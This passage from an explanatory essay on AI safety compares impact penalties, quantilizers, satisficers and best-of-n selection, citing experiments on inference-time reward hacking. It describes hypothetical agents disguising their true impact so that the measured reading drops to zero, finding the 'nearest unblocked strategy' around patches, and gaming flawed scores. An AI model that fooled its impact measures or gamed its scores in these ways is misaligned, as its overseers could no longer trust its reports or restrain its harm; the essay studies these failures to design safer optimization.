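When each unit of disguise lowered the score by only 0.2, both a hard threshold and a scaled penalty led to a true impact of 25. With a required score of 4, the agent can reach a reading of zero at a true impact of 7.64, where it earns 5.53 and loses 1.53 to the disguise. But it can also get a reading of zero and a sufficient score at every true impact from there up to 52, so all these plans tie. The slack method of Saisubramanian and colleagues breaks ties in favor of the task, so it would again select the plan with a true impact of 25. Keeping the cutoff at 9 wouldn't exclude that plan, because its reading is zero.

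## Weakening the search instead of the penalty

A steep penalty gives an agent a reason to disguise its impact, and an agent that searches hard is likely to find a way. In an online discussion of impact measures, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objected more generally that an agent with an impact penalty still optimizes hard for a metric that isn't exactly what people want. He therefore preferred mild optimization, in which the agent looks for a good plan without trying to find the best one.

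He thought adding a perfect impact measure would improve a flawed task score and do only acceptable harm to a correct one. But a slightly wrong measure can make the agent's objective worse, as in the chemical plant that switches to a toxic reaction because it produces less waste. Demski added that some proposed measures had already replaced one problem with another under strong optimization pressure. He took this as a reason to worry about a new measure even if nobody can name a specific flaw in it.

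### The nearest unblocked strategy

Demski called this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it starts researching a drug that isn't on the list. They penalize any AI that gives people drugs by force, and eventually it plans to pay humans to do it. After each patch, the AI's new plan "makes the minimum adjustment necessary" to avoid the penalty.

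According to Arbital, the problem arises when an agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, has too many options for anyone to list, and lacks a complete description of what people value. Programmers who forbid the center square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square is almost the same, but if they forbid heroin, nobody can check every substitute.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a patch as an instruction to maximize a reward subject to constraints. A hard threshold amounts to the same thing. In the running example, the threshold blocks a plan with an impact of 9.5 and a score of 6.16. The nearest permitted plan has an impact of 9 and a score of 6, so the agent gives up less than 3% of its score.

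The agent can make this small adjustment by reducing the plan's actual impact to 9 or by changing the plan so that only its measured impact falls to 9. Switching from heroin to cocaine is like the second option, because the new plan is no longer forbidden but does about as much harm. If the impact measure is accurate, only the first option is available. A plan at the boundary is then a fairly harmless kind of nearest unblocked strategy, because the harm it can do is limited.

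Researchers already train simulated robots to maximize a reward within a cost limit. This is close to a design that maximizes something and excludes bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty. One commenter on the Arbital page thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a system, because the approach "looks totally doomed".

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a precise form of mild optimization, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes the idea in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to carry it out. It ranks the plans by task score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

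Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition. Let D(p) be the base probability of plan p. The quantilizer then chooses a plan in the top fraction with probability

Q(p) = D(p)/q,

and a plan below it with probability zero. A plan on the dividing line gets whatever probability is left. No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the same is true of any outcome. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times. If harm is never negative, the average harm is also at most ten times the base average.

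A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, so doubling every task score wouldn't change its choices. Under a scaled penalty of 0.5, the same doubling raised the agent's impact from 4 to 16. Comparing more plans from the same base distribution doesn't push a quantilizer toward the cutoff either, because it always picks at random from the same top fraction.

### How the base distribution decides the result

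Suppose the designers keep the cutoff at 9, readings are exact, and the base distribution covers only permitted plans. If impacts average about 1 and higher ones become exponentially rarer, the top tenth begins at an impact of 2.3. The chosen plans average 3.3, and only 0.2% of them have impacts between 8 and 9. If all permitted impacts are equally common instead, the top tenth runs from 8.1 to 9, so every chosen plan is close to the cutoff.

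| Fraction kept (q) | Average impact if high impacts are rare | Net value | Average impact if all are equally common | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1.0 | 1.67 | 4.5 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.32 | 6.75 | 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.01 | 8.55 | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 3.12 | 8.96 | 1.98 |
| Highest score only | 9 | 1.95 | 9 | 1.95 |

The best value of q is about 0.02 when high impacts are rare and about 0.7 when all impacts are equally common. A designer who chose 0.1 without knowing the base distribution could get close to the best possible net value of 3.23, or could do worse than picking a permitted plan at random. Demski criticized impact measures for giving people a slider between safety and capability, and acknowledged that mild optimization has the same weakness.

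*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* presents quantilization as a way to address extremal Goodhart. In the running example, quantilization works when boundary plans are unusual, because the quantilizer mostly chooses plans of a familiar size, but it gives little protection when boundary plans are common.

The guarantee on harm varies in the same way. When high impacts are rare, the average harm under the base distribution is 0.10, so a 0.1-quantilizer's average harm can't exceed about 1, and it is actually 0.59. When all impacts are equally common, the base average is 1.35 and the limit is 13.5, which is useless because no permitted plan causes harm greater than 4.05.

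Developers of language models often limit optimization with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a model's behavior has moved from that of an earlier version. *MONA* (2025) argues that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. For example, the two quantilizers are each at a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, from their base distributions, but one has an average impact of 3.3 and the other 8.55.

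Human behavior is an obvious base distribution, since few human plans come close to causing a catastrophe. But the tenfold limit applies to successes too. If one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.1-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. Designers could use a program that proposes better plans, but if they trained it under the hard threshold, its proposals may already cluster near 9, in which case picking at random from the best tenth would change little.

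The limit also depends on treating the whole plan as one choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately, with q = 0.1, could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm that makes it not much harder, in principle, than ordinary optimization.

### Catastrophe through negligence

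Demski conceded that a mild optimizer may cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. Suppose the designers remove the cutoff and rely on a 0.1-quantilizer alone. If high impacts are rare, about one plan in 22,000 in the base distribution is catastrophic. These plans all score in the top tenth, so the quantilizer picks one with probability 1 in 2,200. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%.

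Demski still considered negligence a more acceptable and more tractable problem than the nearest unblocked strategy. Designers can also reduce negligence by keeping the cutoff. With a cutoff of 9 and the normally distributed measurement errors from the earlier example, one plan in 390,000 is catastrophic but measured as permitted. The quantilizer picks such a plan once in 39,000 decisions, or with a 2.5% chance over 1,000 decisions. The earlier search through a million plans had a 92% chance of catastrophe in a single decision. The quantilizer therefore makes the cutoff much more reliable here, even though the impact measure is no more accurate.

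### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose task score reaches a target. With a target of 4 in the running example, it accepts every permitted plan with an impact of 4 or more, including the boundary plan. Unlike an agent that minimizes impact subject to a required score, it does not prefer the plan with an impact of 4.

The satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it finds plans. If it starts with small plans and gradually enlarges them, it stops at an impact of about 4. If it draws plans at random until one is good enough, it behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the share of plans that reach the target. That share is 56% if all permitted impacts are equally common, and the average impact of the chosen plan is then 6.5. If high impacts are rare, the share is 1.8% and the average impact is 5. But if the satisficer gets its suggestions from an ordinary optimizer, the first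 suggestion is the boundary plan, which it accepts.

A high target also leaves a satisficer with only plans near the cutoff to choose from. For a target score of 5.9, only plans with impacts between 8.7 and 9 qualify without crossing the cutoff.

MIRI discusses a related objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer because maximizing is an effective way to reach a target. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if its base distribution makes handing decisions to a maximizer very improbable. A base distribution modeled on human behavior may not, since people already hand many decisions to optimizing software.

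### Experiments with weaker selection

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments, a mix of games and simulated robot tasks, with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and did better on the real task than the ordinary agent in all three environments. But a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two environments, quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent. Much of their advantage over the ordinary agent may therefore have come simply from imitating people.

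Recent experiments have mostly used best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* calls this almost as good as quantilizing. Best-of-n can't make any outcome more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so best-of-10 has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it returns only outputs the original model could produce, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's rarity and the number of candidates. Best-of-n with a small n is therefore a form of mild optimization. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), most other search methods for language models are designed to maximize the reward as if it were exact, and don't account for overoptimization.

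Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, made a scoring model agree with true quality except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. As n grew, best-of-n first improved the answers and then made them worse. They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random but favors higher scores. With the right amount of randomness, it achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In more realistic tests with trained scoring models, tuning n or the randomness also avoided the decline. When a scoring model always disagreed with true quality, the best choice was not to select at all.

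Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection strengthens. They state it for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its score falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer falls from 21% for n = 1 to 9% for n = 8, rises to 70% for n = 255 and falls to 37% for n = 1,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if true quality has a single peak as the score rises, as net value does in the running example. Otherwise, designers who stop at the first decline may miss a later improvement, and those who see an improvement may still face another decline.

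The tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues needs samples of true quality. To apply it to an impact penalty, designers would have to measure the true harm of plans across the range, including some near the cutoff. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and recommends limiting optimization on principle, either by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

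The experiment closest to a hard threshold is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and a simulator that predicted the result of each candidate movement, with errors added to the predictions. One selection rule removed every movement predicted to be unsafe and took the highest-scoring one that remained. With errors in the predicted positions of objects, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it compared 5 candidates, and in 161 when it compared 75. A stronger search with a noisy cutoff should produce such an increase, but some of it may arise because the count leaves out decisions where no candidate was predicted to be safe, and these become rarer with more candidates.

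More search improved average results in a wider test with 60 tasks and a rule that added safety and task scores together. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over three kinds of prediction error, and to 49.8% with perfect predictions. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the errors and to 4.5% without them.

Khattar and colleagues then kept 75 candidates and made the selection softer. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm responded too strongly, a softer setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. The improvement was smaller for errors in object positions, and no setting was best for every kind of error. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the 4.3-point gain in safe completion is only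 about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes were independent. They applied soft selection to the combined score and not to the rule that removed unsafe movements, so the improvement might not carry over to a search under a hard threshold.

Designers can also lower doubtful scores and still choose the top candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic selection rule of this kind improves on best-of-n in a simplified model. With an impact cutoff, a pessimistic rule would raise the measured impact of unfamiliar plans, so a plan just under the cutoff would pass only if the measure was known to be reliable for similar plans.
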